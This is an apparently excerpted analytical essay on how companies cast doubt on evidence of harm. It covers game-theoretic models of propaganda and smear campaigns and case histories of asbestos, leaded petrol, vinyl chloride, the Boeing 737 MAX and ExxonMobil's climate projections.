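| Scientists' belief in harm | Reports needed to reach the target | Cost of regulation without a campaign | Cost of the campaign plus the remaining regulation |
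|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.80 | 3.0 | 64 | 41 |
| 0.99 | 7.7 | 98 | 87 |
| 0.999 | 11.0 | 100 | 121 |

When scientists' belief is at 0.30, citizens' belief is already below the target of 0.33, and the industry buys no reports. As evidence accumulates and scientists grow more concerned, the industry buys just enough reports to keep citizens' belief at 0.33. When scientists' belief is slightly above 0.995, the industry is paying for almost nine reports, and the campaign costs as much as it saves. Beyond that point, the industry stops buying reports, and citizens' belief jumps from 0.33 to the scientists' level.

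The industry buys either the whole series of reports or none, rather than tapering off, because half a campaign would leave it worse off than no campaign. With scientists at 0.99, the first report saves about 2 and costs 10, while the sixth saves about 20. The savings from the later reports have to make up for the losses on the earlier ones.

There is also a price above which the industry never starts, whatever scientists think. Since q²(1 − q) is never more than 4/27, no report in this example can save more than about 20.5. Bramoullé and Orset's general version lets the damage per unit grow with pollution, and the ceiling on the cost of a report is then

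(4/27) × ln(k) × b(d₀ + d·e₀)² / (b + d)².

Here e₀ is how much the industry would pollute without regulation, b is how quickly its benefit from each extra unit falls, d₀ is the damage from the first unit, and d is how quickly the damage per unit grows. In the paper's example, the ceiling is about 8 and a report costs 5. The industry aims for a public belief of 0.30 and gives up once scientists' belief reaches 0.97.

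More reliable experiments bring scientists to the truth faster, but they also raise k, because citizens can't tell the industry's reports from real experiments. The reports become more persuasive, and the industry campaigns over a wider range of scientific opinion.

In the version published in 2018, Bramoullé and Orset also identify a condition under which an industry misleads the public more when the government taxes pollution than when it limits pollution directly. This is likely because a taxed firm pays for the pollution it still emits as well as for reducing its pollution.

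### Did tobacco and oil companies stop?

Bramoullé and Orset think their result helps to explain the long gap between scientific agreement and effective rules, and the sudden reversals of industry groups on tobacco and climate change. Those reversals came very late. The tobacco companies held to their "open question" position for more than forty years. After Greenpeace exposed ExxonMobil's support for groups that denied climate change, the company stopped funding one of them, the Competitive Enterprise Institute. But it gave more than $2 million to other such groups in 2007, according to a book cited in *Merchants of Doubt* (Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon, 2016).

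A defender of the model could reply that the stopping point depends heavily on the price of a report. If a report in the example cost 2 instead of 10, the industry would continue until the odds of harm passed ninety trillion to one, which in practice means forever. A company that already has a research committee and a public relations firm may well find the next report cheap. This reply saves the model but weakens its prediction, because nobody can observe the price of a report or the exact probability of harm that scientists assign, so almost any stopping date would fit.

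Companies may also move to a question that is still open. Bramoullé and Orset date the tobacco industry's denials about active smoking to the 1950s and 1960s, and its denials about second-hand smoke to the 1970s through the 1990s. This shift to a question on which scientists were less certain seems to fit the model, but the companies didn't concede the first question when they took up the second. Anyone suing them could have used an admission in court, which gave them another reason to hold out that the model doesn't include.

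The model also leaves out direct lobbying. Bramoullé and Orset suspect that if it were included, lobbying would jump when campaigning collapses. They also note that a cap on political donations could shift money into misleading the public. The model has no environmental groups, whose opposition would probably make the industry spend more at first and give up sooner. Because the model has only one scientific question, whether the pollution is harmful, it can't represent industrial distraction.

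Its most important assumption is that citizens never discount what the industry tells them. Bramoullé and Orset defend this in two ways. Citizens may not know that the industry paid for a report, because companies and the scientists they fund often hide it. Or they may mistake news coverage for a fair picture of the evidence when a journalist has given equal space to independent scientists and people working for the industry. Both are plausible, but the result depends on how far they hold. If citizens treated two industry reports as worth one real experiment, the price ceiling in the example would fall by half, from 20.5 to about 10.3, and a campaign at a price of 10 would barely be worth starting. If they ignored industry reports completely, k would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and no campaign would be worth starting at any price.

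### Who should pay for the research

A government that follows public opinion also has odd reasons to fund science. It judges its success by how well off citizens think they are, so it benefits when they are falsely reassured. In one of Bramoullé and Orset's examples, scientists initially put the probability of harm at 0.90, and the industry stops trying to mislead the public once that belief reaches 0.87. With no new research, the industry stays silent and citizens share the scientists' concern. But a few new experiments might by chance make the scientists slightly less sure, and the industry could then reassure citizens. Citizens' average belief in the harm is lowest when the government funds four experiments. Many more experiments would settle the question, and the industry could no longer mislead citizens.

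An independent funding agency does better, but its funding decisions are extreme. When harm seems likely, it pays for far more research than would otherwise be worthwhile, so that the industry can't create doubt. When harm seems unlikely, it funds almost none, because a little research could help the industry more than the public. In one simulation with scientists starting at 0.90, society achieves about 10% of the best possible welfare if the government controls research funding and about 53% if an independent agency does.

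### A propagandist who only tells the truth

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, show that an industry may not need to produce its own reports, as it must in Bramoullé and Orset's model. They simulate a community of scientists comparing two actions. The familiar one succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more often, say 55% of the time, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than the familiar one. In a dispute over a dangerous product, the new action might be to restrict the product.

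Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the new action is better. In every round, those who think it is probably better try it a fixed number of times, and the rest stick with the familiar action, which produces no new evidence. The scientists share their results with colleagues and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The simulation ends when all of them are more than 99% sure that the new action is better, or when all have stopped trying it.

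Policymakers do no research. They start out skeptical, with an average confidence of 25%, and learn from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who sees every scientist's results and passes on only those in which the new action did badly. In many of the simulations, this selective sharing left policymakers almost certain of the wrong answer while the scientists agreed on the right one.

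The propagandist depends on studies that point the wrong way by chance. For an action that succeeds 55% of the time, about 26% of studies with 10 trials will record more failures than successes. With 100 trials the share is 13%, and with 1,000 trials it is under 0.1%. Misleading studies are also rarer when the effect is larger. If the action succeeded 70% of the time, only about 5% of 10-trial studies would point the wrong way. Small effects and small studies are common in medicine, where people vary a lot and clinical trials are expensive.

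### When more science makes things worse

A larger scientific community is often easier to misrepresent, and we can calculate why from the model's rules. A policymaker's belief depends on the total number of successes minus the total number of failures. At a 55% success rate, an average 10-trial study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so each scientist the policymaker listens to contributes +1 per round. Misleading studies are rarer but more lopsided, with about three more failures than successes on average. Averaged over all the scientists in the community, they give the propagandist about −0.8 per scientist per round.

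Suppose a policymaker has time to listen to five scientists. If there are only six in the field, the five contribute +5 and the propagandist contributes about −4.7, so the policymaker slowly learns the truth. If there are 20, the five still contribute +5, but the propagandist can choose from 20 studies and contributes about −16. The extra scientists have done nothing wrong, but the policymaker hears about their results only when those results are misleading.

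In this example the policymaker has to follow about 79% of the field to make progress, partly because some results arrive twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. If the policymaker ignored the repeats, following about 44% would be enough. When Weatherall and colleagues reran their simulations without this double counting, the propagandist was weaker but the overall pattern was similar. Larger studies help much more than ignoring repeats. With 100 trials in each study, following about 8% of the field is enough even if the repeats count twice.

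The same calculation explains when a long debate does harm. Each round adds evidence from both sides, so a longer debate helps whichever side contributes more. When Weatherall and colleagues set the success rate at 70% with 20 trials per study, policymakers did better if the scientists were slow to agree, because they had longer to learn. At 55% with five trials per study, policymakers did better if the scientists agreed quickly, before the propagandist could pass on many more failures. In earlier work with this kind of model, scientists were often more reliable when they shared results less widely and took longer to agree. But if a propagandist is contributing more than the scientists, that slower process harms the people who rely on them.

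Weatherall and colleagues also model a propagandist that runs its own experiments and publishes only the convenient results. Its best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish the 450 or so failures. A single study with 1,000 trials would almost certainly support the truth, leaving the propagandist with nothing to publish. In this version, more independent scientists always help, because the propagandist can no longer use their work. Sharing other people's results is often more effective for the propagandist than running its own studies, especially in a large field with a difficult question. It is also cheaper and harder to criticize.

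A journalist can unintentionally have a similar effect. In another version, policymakers learn only from a reporter who presents one result on each side in every round. They still reach the truth eventually, because the results in favour of the better action are stronger on average, but they take much longer than if the reporter chose results at random. A federal policy called the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues in roughly this way from 1949 to 1987.

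The simulated policymakers are careful with numbers but don't consider why one source sends them only failures. A real official might, and health agencies often pool all the published studies on a question, which amounts to listening to every scientist. In the 10-trial example, an agency that did this would still learn the truth, but only about a fifth as fast as normal if it also counted the propagandist's copies. But it can't pool unpublished studies. Weatherall and colleagues say that a simulation alone can't establish that selective sharing delayed tobacco regulation, but they take their simulation as support for historians who have argued that it did.

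### Doubt about the messenger

Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon drop the assumption that anyone is naive. Their policymaker reasons perfectly and knows that the firm opposes every rule, so the policymaker ignores what the firm says about the harm and relies on a campaign group that knows exactly how serious it is. The firm still has an opening because making a rule takes time and effort, however strict or lenient the rule is.

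That cost is realistic. In the United States, an agency has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and reply to the substantive ones. If the rule would cost industry $100 million or more, the agency must also show that the benefits exceed the costs. The "Better Regulation" reforms that British American Tobacco promoted in Europe added work of this kind. If Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon are right, such procedures not only slow rules down but also make it easier for doubt to stop them.

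For example, using invented numbers, suppose a mild harm requires a rule of strictness 2, a serious harm requires one of strictness 6, and the harm has a 25% chance of being serious. The policymaker's loss is the squared difference between the strictness needed and the strictness chosen, where having no rule counts as strictness 0. Making any rule adds 16 to this loss. The policymaker will therefore make a rule only if the expected strictness needed is above 4, the square root of 16.

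The campaign group may be moderate and lobby only when the harm is serious, or radical and always lobby. If the policymaker thinks there is a 10% chance that the group is radical, its lobbying raises the policymaker's estimate of the probability of serious harm from 25% to 77%. The expected strictness needed is then about 5.1, and the policymaker makes a rule. If the policymaker instead thought the chance was one in three, the estimate would rise only to 50%, the expected strictness needed would be exactly 4, and the rule would no longer be worth making. The firm can therefore stop the rule without saying anything about the harm, if it can raise the policymaker's estimate of the chance that the group is radical from 10% to one in three.

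### A smear or a think tank

One way to raise suspicion is to pay for an investigation of the group. The policymaker knows that the investigation is biased, so a guilty verdict has no effect if the investigation would find any group guilty. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon give the example of an investigation that always exposes a radical group but also condemns a moderate one half the time. A guilty verdict then raises the suspicion that the group is radical from 10% to only 18%.

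To reach 33%, the firm has to be more selective in its accusations, condemning every radical group but only two in nine moderate ones. Guilty verdicts then occur 30% of the time, and a third of them are true. In the other 70% of cases, the investigation clears the group, the policymaker trusts the group completely, and the firm faces the strictest possible rule if the harm is serious. The risk is still worth taking, because the chance of any rule falls from 32.5% to 17.5%.

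The smear works only if the cost of making a rule is in a middle range. In this example, if the cost were below 9, the policymaker would make a rule even with no trust in the group. If it were above about 26, the policymaker wouldn't act on the group's word even without a smear, so the firm would have no reason to pay for one.

Alternatively, the firm can found a think tank that also lobbies the policymaker. A moderate think tank lobbies only when the harm is mild, and a radical one always claims that it is mild. If the think tank and the campaign group both lobby, the policymaker can't tell which to believe. If only the group lobbies, the policymaker knows that the harm is serious. The firm therefore wants a think tank that might be radical, because one that everyone trusted would reveal serious harm by staying silent.

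In 2016 Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon concluded that a firm would found a think tank when rulemaking cost too little for a smear to work, even if it cost nothing. In the middle range of rulemaking costs, the smear was better for the firm toward the top, and the think tank was sometimes better toward the bottom. The journal version, Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), reverses part of this, finding that a think tank makes the firm worse off unless it creates enough doubt to stop the rule completely. The later result makes more sense because a second lobbyist such as a think tank, even a biased one, gives the policymaker more information, so rules fit the harm more closely. In the model a strict rule costs the firm disproportionately more than a lenient one, so the firm loses more from the strict rules than it gains from the lenient ones.

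In the 2020 version the two tactics can often produce exactly the same doubt. In the example, a think tank with a 30% chance of being radical also cuts the chance of a rule to 17.5%. The choice then depends mostly on whether the firm can bind itself. An accusation carries weight only if the policymaker believes that the firm would also have published a report clearing the group, and the firm would obviously prefer to bury such a report. A firm that can commit to publishing either way can use the smear. One that can't may do better with a think tank, because the mix of people on its staff changes slowly and everyone can see it. (If a serious harm calls for much stricter rules than a mild one and rules are fairly cheap to make, the smear is more profitable, and a think tank may not pay at all.)

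Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon point to the American Enterprise Institute, where one fellow has written in favour of carbon taxes and another has described climate activism as a "secular religion". This mixture fits the model, but one would expect the same of any institution that hires people who disagree.

Their main example of a smear fits less well. In 1996 Frederick Seitz, chairman of the Marshall Institute, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer in the Wall Street Journal of altering a chapter of a United Nations climate report to "deceive policy makers and the public". Santer had edited the chapter in response to comments from other scientists. He and 40 colleagues wrote a rebuttal, but the newspaper cut it heavily and left out the colleagues' names. Many readers probably couldn't judge the dispute and came away with the impression that there were two sides. It is hard to believe that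 they took the accusation seriously because they expected Seitz to publish an acquittal if he found one. Such readers are closer to the credulous public of Bramoullé and Orset than to a policymaker who reasons perfectly.

The 2020 version also has the surprising result that smears and think tanks leave the policymaker better off, because they spare it the work of making some rules. This counts only the policymaker's own costs and goals, so it doesn't mean that the public gains.

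### Conditions for a profitable campaign

The models suggest that misleading the public pays when a rule would cost the firm much more than the campaign, and when whoever decides on the rule relies on other people to report the evidence. The firm also needs some uncertainty to exploit, such as remaining doubt among scientists, small studies with mixed results, or doubt about whether a critic is honest. It has very little opportunity to profit this way when large studies show the harm clearly and the official deciding on the rule reads all of them and can act at little cost.

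The models differ on what happens once scientists are sure. Bramoullé and Orset expect the misleading campaign to end. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, the propagandist pays nothing to share a result, so it has no reason to stop while misleading studies keep appearing. In Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon's model, the advocacy group knows the truth from the start, but the firm can still block a rule by raising doubts about the group. Companies that kept misleading the public after scientists reached a consensus may therefore have been trying to discredit the people reporting it, or may just have had misleading studies they could share at little expense.

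Each model also depends on an assumption. Bramoullé and Orset assume that citizens give weight to industry reports, and Weatherall and colleagues assume that policymakers don't correct for how someone has selected the evidence they see. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon assume that rules are costly to make. If making a rule cost nothing, their policymaker would always make one, and neither a smear nor a think tank would save the firm any money.

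## Harms that are slow or hard to trace

A company can keep people unsure whether its product is harmful only as long as outsiders have trouble finding out, and this is much harder for some kinds of harm than others. Someone who falls off a broken ladder knows at once what happened and can find out who made the ladder. Asbestos dust is harder to identify as a cause because a person who breathes it may feel well for thirty years and then develop a cancer that smokers also get.

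When a harm appears late, affects only some of the people exposed, has other possible causes and has scattered victims, neither the victims nor their doctors can easily connect it to the product. Proving the connection then takes large studies over many years. Until those studies are finished, a company that denies the harm is unlikely to be proved wrong, so it can probably keep denying it for a long time.

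### Four features of an insidious injury

*Coping with Insidious Injuries*, Calhoun and Hiller's 1988 paper on the asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville, calls an injury "insidious" when the link between its cause and its symptoms is obscure. The paper names four features that can obscure this link.

A long delay between exposure and illness makes a new product look safe, because nobody has used it for long enough to fall ill. The delay also reduces how much a company must set aside for future claims. At 5% interest, a company that expects to pay $100 in thirty years needs only about $23 today to cover it. The managers who choose to stay silent will probably have retired by then. None of the senior people behind Johns-Manville's original concealment lived to face its consequences.

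A product may also harm only some of the people exposed to it. Coworkers who stay healthy then look like evidence that the product is harmless, and the company can blame the victim's constitution. Asbestos executives did this when they attributed lung disease to "individual susceptibilities".

Attribution is even harder when the disease has other causes. Selikoff (1964) followed a group of insulation workers and found 45 deaths from cancer of the lung or pleura (the lining around the lungs), where national rates predicted 6.6. That is about 38 more deaths than expected, but nobody can tell from the count which deaths were the extra ones. This effect was very large, and when an effect is small, even the excess is hard to establish, which makes it easier for companies to share their research selectively.

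The last feature is dispersal. When victims live far apart, each doctor sees one puzzling case and the patients never meet.

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, was a slow hazard but had only some of these features. *Vinyl Chloride* recounts that in 1959 a Dow toxicologist warned a counterpart at B.F. Goodrich, in confidence, that the accepted exposure limit was likely to cause "rather appreciable injury". In late 1972 the manufacturers learned that an Italian researcher had found cancers in animals at half that limit, and they avoided mentioning this at a meeting with American officials the following summer. Then, in early 1974, newspapers reported that three workers at a single Goodrich plant in Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer so rare that three cases in one factory clearly implicated the gas. The companies were as willing as the asbestos makers to keep quiet,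 but they could not do so for long after workers began to die.

### What the asbestos companies knew

Asbestos has all four features. Its fibres resist fire and can be woven, sprayed or packed, so builders and shipyards used it widely. Their durability also keeps inhaled fibres in the lungs. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, develops over 10 to 30 years. Lung cancer usually takes 20 to 30 years to appear, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the linings of the chest and abdomen, takes 20 to 40.

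Researchers linked these diseases to asbestos one at a time. A British government study in 1930 established that asbestos dust scars the lungs. Case reports from 1935 onward suggested a link with lung cancer, and a British study confirmed it in 1955. Scientists tied mesothelioma to asbestos only around 1960. Hardly anyone gets mesothelioma without exposure to asbestos, so it should have been as easy to trace as angiosarcoma, but medical researchers did not recognize the disease until the 1940s.

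In 1935 Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's general counsel, wrote privately to Sumner Simpson, president of the second-largest asbestos producer, that it was in their interest for asbestosis to "receive the minimum of publicity". The industry's trade journal, which customers also read, repeatedly agreed not to print the British findings.

In 1936 Brown and Simpson organized joint funding for research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State. Simpson thought the results might go to doctors, "providing it is of the right type and would not injure our companies". The contract let the funders decide whether to publish anything and required the laboratory to submit manuscripts for their approval. An October 1948 letter to Brown about a draft report of animal experiments, now in the online archive ToxicDocs, calls the tumour results inconclusive and recommends deleting the whole paragraph headed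 "Neoplasm" (tumour). The results may well have been inconclusive, but in that case the report should have said so.

Some of the published research was misleading without being false. Industry studies in the 1950s stressed that *asbestosis* did not cause cancer, which readers could easily take to mean that *asbestos* did not.

Lilienfeld (1991), in *The silence*, concludes that the asbestos industry and many of its insurers systematically developed evidence that asbestos causes cancer and then suppressed it. *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* goes further and denies that there was ever a legitimate dispute about the link to cancer. That claim is too strong for the 1930s and 1940s, when evidence from outside the industry consisted mostly of individual cases, though the companies' control over publication helped limit that evidence.

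Calhoun and Hiller report that Johns-Manville did not tell employees when medical examinations showed signs of disease, and that the outside doctor for one plant apparently didn't know until 1972 that the plant used asbestos. Reba Rudkin, who worked at a California plant for 29 years, accused the company of hiding his illness from him and from the doctors it had hired to examine him. In *Johns-Manville Products Corp. v. Superior Court* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed his claim to proceed, though Rudkin had died of lung cancer by then. The court had to assume his allegations were true when deciding whether the claim could proceed, so the ruling doesn't prove them.

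The conduct shown in the letters meets most of the definition of obscuring research on risk, because the companies had evidence and deliberately presented it as weaker than it was. There is less evidence that they aimed to delay regulation, since the companies wrote mainly about publicity and defeating workers' claims for compensation.

### The navy, the employers and the case for the defence

Because asbestosis takes years to appear, even researchers who didn't sell asbestos could underestimate its risk. In 1945 researchers working with the US Navy X-rayed 1,074 men who covered pipes in shipyards, found three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had done it for less than ten years, according to the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court's opinion in *Clarence Borel, Plaintiff-appellee, v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation et al* (1973). All three cases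 were among the only 54 or so men who had worked long enough for the disease to be likely to show, a rate of about 1 in 18, compared with 1 in 358 overall. When Selikoff's team examined 1,522 insulation workers twenty years later, almost half had signs of asbestosis, as did more than 90% of those with over forty years in the trade.

The legal scholar Richard Epstein used such studies to defend the companies in *Manville*, written just after that company's bankruptcy in 1982. He argued that the relevant research was public and that the best of it was wrongly optimistic. A major government study in 1938 had suggested that new cases would probably stop if factories kept dust below a certain level. Epstein thought that employers, who controlled the dust, should have been held responsible for it instead of the suppliers of a common mineral. He also objected that judges were applying a duty to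 test and warn that no court had announced when the companies sold the asbestos.

The point about changing law has merit, but the letters contradict the claim that everything was public. Epstein complained that the Fifth Circuit had cited no private knowledge that the suppliers withheld. That was a fair criticism of the court's 1973 opinion, but a plaintiff's lawyer had found Simpson's papers in 1977, five years before Epstein wrote.

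Others have examined the government's responsibility. In *Government and Navy knowledge regarding health hazards of asbestos*, Franke and Paustenbach (2011) drew on more than 300 documents and judged the navy among the best-informed organizations in the world on these hazards. In 1941 the head of its preventive medicine division told the Surgeon General of the Navy, "I am certain that we are not protecting the men as we should." The navy continued to specify asbestos for its ships, and in 1952 it refused to stop stockpiling one type even though glass fibre was available for some uses. A client involved in asbestos litigation paid for some of this research, but the memos are clear without the paper's commentary.

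Schachtman Law's *The United States Government's Role in the Asbestos Mess*, by a lawyer who defended suppliers, adds that navy rules required asbestos to be unpacked on shore, so men on board never saw any warning on the package. The lawyer also accuses navy lawyers of encouraging sick workers to sue suppliers, which let the government recover the benefits it had paid them. He recalls seeing letters to this effect but no longer has them. He also claims that the navy hid the hazard from its civilian workers, but this is hard to reconcile with a 1947 safety bulletin, quoted by Franke and Paustenbach, that warned them about the dust.

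These defences conflict, because the navy could not have known all about the danger if it was unclear until 1964, and if the navy did know, its suppliers could have known too. Several organizations probably knew enough to do more than they did. What their leaders knew was also of little use to the men doing the work. Clarence Borel, the insulation worker in the 1973 case, knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed that it "dissolves as it hits your lungs".

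### Forty years to a reckoning

Borel had handled insulation from many manufacturers over 33 years, and the court accepted that nobody could tell which exposure had made him ill. It still held the manufacturers liable, because none had warned the workers who used its products or tested how the products affected them. Borel died before the ruling, and the jury had set the damages at $79,436.

His case opened the way for thousands of others. Johns-Manville faced 159 new suits in 1976 and 792 in 1978. By Epstein's count, it had about 16,500 claims pending when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982 and was receiving 500 more each month. It was still profitable, with assets of $2.3 billion at the end of 1981, but it expected the claims to exceed its net worth. In 1986 the court approved a plan that created a trust for victims. The trust was to pay out $2.5 to $3 billion and eventually own most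 of the company.

The company eventually paid, about fifty years after Brown's letter, but Calhoun and Hiller doubt that the outcome would deter anyone. They write that nothing in the lawsuits suggests that managers in a similar position would be badly advised, in purely economic terms, to hide the problem as long as possible and then fight every case.

### Lead in petrol

Authorities treated the fast and slow harms of leaded petrol very differently. In the early 1920s General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after exposure to the compound, some of them hallucinating violently. Newspapers reported the deaths, and several cities and states banned the fuel. By May 1925 the manufacturer had suspended sales and the US Surgeon General had called a conference.

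Exhaust from leaded gasoline slowly harmed everyone who breathed it. A committee appointed after the 1925 conference on the fuel examined about 250 drivers and garage workers in Ohio over a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might cause less obvious illness and urged the government to keep studying the risk. Sales resumed in 1926, and the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

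Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the manufacturer and ran an industry-funded laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, led that work. He held that a useful product should stay on sale unless someone showed that it was actually doing harm. His own studies found none. He concluded that people naturally carry some lead, that the body excretes about as much as it takes in, and that poisoning doesn't occur below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. (American health authorities now single out children with 3.5 or more for follow-up.)

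Kehoe's standard, though it sounds scientific, is very hard to meet when everybody is exposed, because researchers need unexposed people for comparison. By the 1930s such people were difficult to find. Kehoe measured the lead in the bodies of villagers in rural Mexico, far from traffic, and took it as evidence of a natural level, but the villagers were eating from lead-glazed pottery.

The geochemist Clair Patterson became interested in lead exposure because contamination kept spoiling the samples he was using to work out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes. In a 1965 paper he argued that Kehoe and others had confused *typical* levels of lead with *natural* ones, and that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors. He and his colleagues later found evidence of the rise in layers of Greenland ice. This work removed the main reason for thinking that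 ordinary exposure was harmless, though it did not prove that anyone was ill.

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973. Three years later a federal appeals court upheld the rule, holding that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of harm, which reversed Kehoe's standard. Between 1976 and 1980, the use of lead in petrol fell by about half and the average level in Americans' blood fell by 37%, which made the link between the two very hard to dispute. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

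Intent to mislead is harder to establish for leaded gasoline than for asbestos. Kehoe published his results and defended them openly, and he may have believed them to the end. Whether or not anyone was lying, his mistake could go uncorrected for forty years because the harm was slow and affected everyone.

### Why airlines investigate in the open

Unlike an insidious injury, an airliner crash happens in a moment, kills people whose names are on record, and leaves wreckage that can be identified. When two British Comet jets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, investigators raised wreckage from the seabed and repeatedly pressurized another Comet's cabin in a water tank until it split. By that autumn they had traced the crashes to metal fatigue.

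A manufacturer or airline can't hide a crash, so it gains more from learning the cause than from disputing that anything happened. Aviation institutions build on this incentive. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, and people suing over a crash may not use the board's reports as evidence. This restriction eases a problem Calhoun and Hiller saw with asbestos, where the threat of lawsuits gave managers a reason to withhold what they knew.

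Near misses are less visible than crashes, and airlines handled them badly at first. In December 1974, a TWA flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. Crashes made reform urgent, but someone still had to collect evidence of near misses. In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential system for reporting them. NASA receives the reports and removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations.

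### The 737 MAX

Companies may withhold information about a risk even when the harm would be highly visible, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. The two learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, but they did not correct their account. The group's report omitted MCAS, as did the manuals and training materials for US airlines.

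Other Boeing employees had described the change to a different part of the FAA, so the company did not hide it from the whole agency. In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud. But Boeing had a clear interest in keeping training requirements light, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Even then the cause was open to argument, because the airline had made maintenance errors and the crew had struggled to respond, and Boeing drew attention to both. Boeing told pilots about MCAS within two weeks, but the 737 MAX kept flying. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days.

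Before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, outsiders could not see that the plane had a dangerous flaw, and they depended on Boeing to tell them about its software. A company can therefore conceal the risk of a rare failure much as it can conceal the risk of a slow disease, but for less time, because one accident brings in investigators with the power to take the machine apart.

### Does it matter who gets hurt?

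Airlines have a strong reason to demand answers from an aircraft manufacturer, because their passengers can book with another airline and their pilots fly in the same planes and belong to unions. Smokers were customers too, but that did little to protect them while they couldn't see what cigarettes were doing to them.

Workers are often easier to study than customers because they share a workplace and their employer knows who they are. The employer may also control their medical records, as Johns-Manville did. Selikoff could trace what had happened to insulation workers because their union had membership records and had asked for the research. Bystanders usually have no union and cannot protest by refusing to buy the product. Children who breathed lead from exhaust, for example, had not bought the fuel, and their parents could not have noticed the loss of a few IQ points.

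People who will fall ill in the future are in the weakest position. In Johns-Manville's bankruptcy, the court appointed a representative to bargain for future victims of the company's asbestos, many of whom had already breathed the dust without knowing it would make them sick. Such a representative can protect their share of the money but can't testify to an injury nobody has suffered yet. Who is harmed therefore matters mostly because it affects whether anyone will notice the harm and have the means to investigate it.

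When a harm is slow or hard to trace, companies seem able to conceal it for much longer, but they seem only slightly more likely to try. Twenty-nine years passed between Brown's letter and Selikoff's 1964 study, fifteen between Dow's private warning and the news from Kentucky, and two between the Boeing pilots' discovery and the disclosure of MCAS. These cases are famous scandals rather than a representative sample, and nobody has counted the companies that found a slow harm and promptly reported it.

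Denial can also continue after the evidence becomes clear. *Ongoing downplaying of the carcinogenicity of chrysotile asbestos by vested interests* describes how the industry still promotes the "safe use" of the most common type of asbestos and has helped prevent bans in several countries. The US Navy faced the same slow harm and handled it poorly, but it measured the dust and printed warnings. The Navy needed asbestos to build ships but, unlike Johns-Manville, had no asbestos sales to protect.

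## Profits, substitutes and rivalry within an industry

A company doesn't always dispute evidence that threatens its sales. How hard it disputes the evidence probably depends on how much it would lose if a regulator acted, whether its competitors will make the same claims, and whether any of them would welcome regulation.

If a hazardous product earns most of a firm's profit and nothing can replace it, a strict rule threatens the firm's survival, so the firm will spend heavily to prevent the rule. *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2020) describes climate politics as a contest between owners of assets that worsen climate change, such as fossil fuel plants, and owners of assets that climate change threatens, such as coastal property. It concludes that obstruction by the owners of polluting assets has been a large barrier to action.

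**Coordination.** Doubt about a product's risks helps every company that sells it, so each would like the others to pay for creating that doubt. A single competitor that admits the risks can also undermine it. A trade association reduces both problems by collecting dues and giving its members a shared public position, as the tobacco companies' joint research committee did.

Companies can more easily play down evidence of their products' risks when no important firm in the industry would gain from stricter rules, because a firm that would gain has the money, expertise and motive to publicize that evidence.

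### What Exxon projected

Oil companies' sales are tied to their product's hazard as closely as any industry's could be. Burning petrol produces carbon dioxide, so a refinery can't remove it beforehand as it could an impurity.

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) tested how well the company understood global warming. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 scientific papers that company staff had written or co-written. Twelve of these sources contained a total of 16 temperature projections. Company scientists built or ran the models for 12 of the projections, mostly with academic collaborators, and reproduced the other four from outside work.

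The team compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 where the projection ran that far. Ten of the 16 passed, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming rates included zero. But a good climate model can mispredict temperature if its user misjudges future emissions, so the team also compared warming per unit of extra heat trapped. When carbon dioxide rises from a concentration C₀ to C, it traps about 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) extra watts per square metre, or 3.7 for a doubling. Twelve of the 16 passed this second test.

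If each graph or table counts once, however many scenarios it contains, the pass counts are 10 out of 12 and 9 out of 12. These counts produce the widely quoted range of 63% to 83%, the share of projections that matched later measurements. Bommasani and colleagues wrongly describe this range as the accuracy of the modelling itself.

The company's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from roughly the same period. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming temperatures won't change. The company's projections averaged 67%. The three scenarios that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

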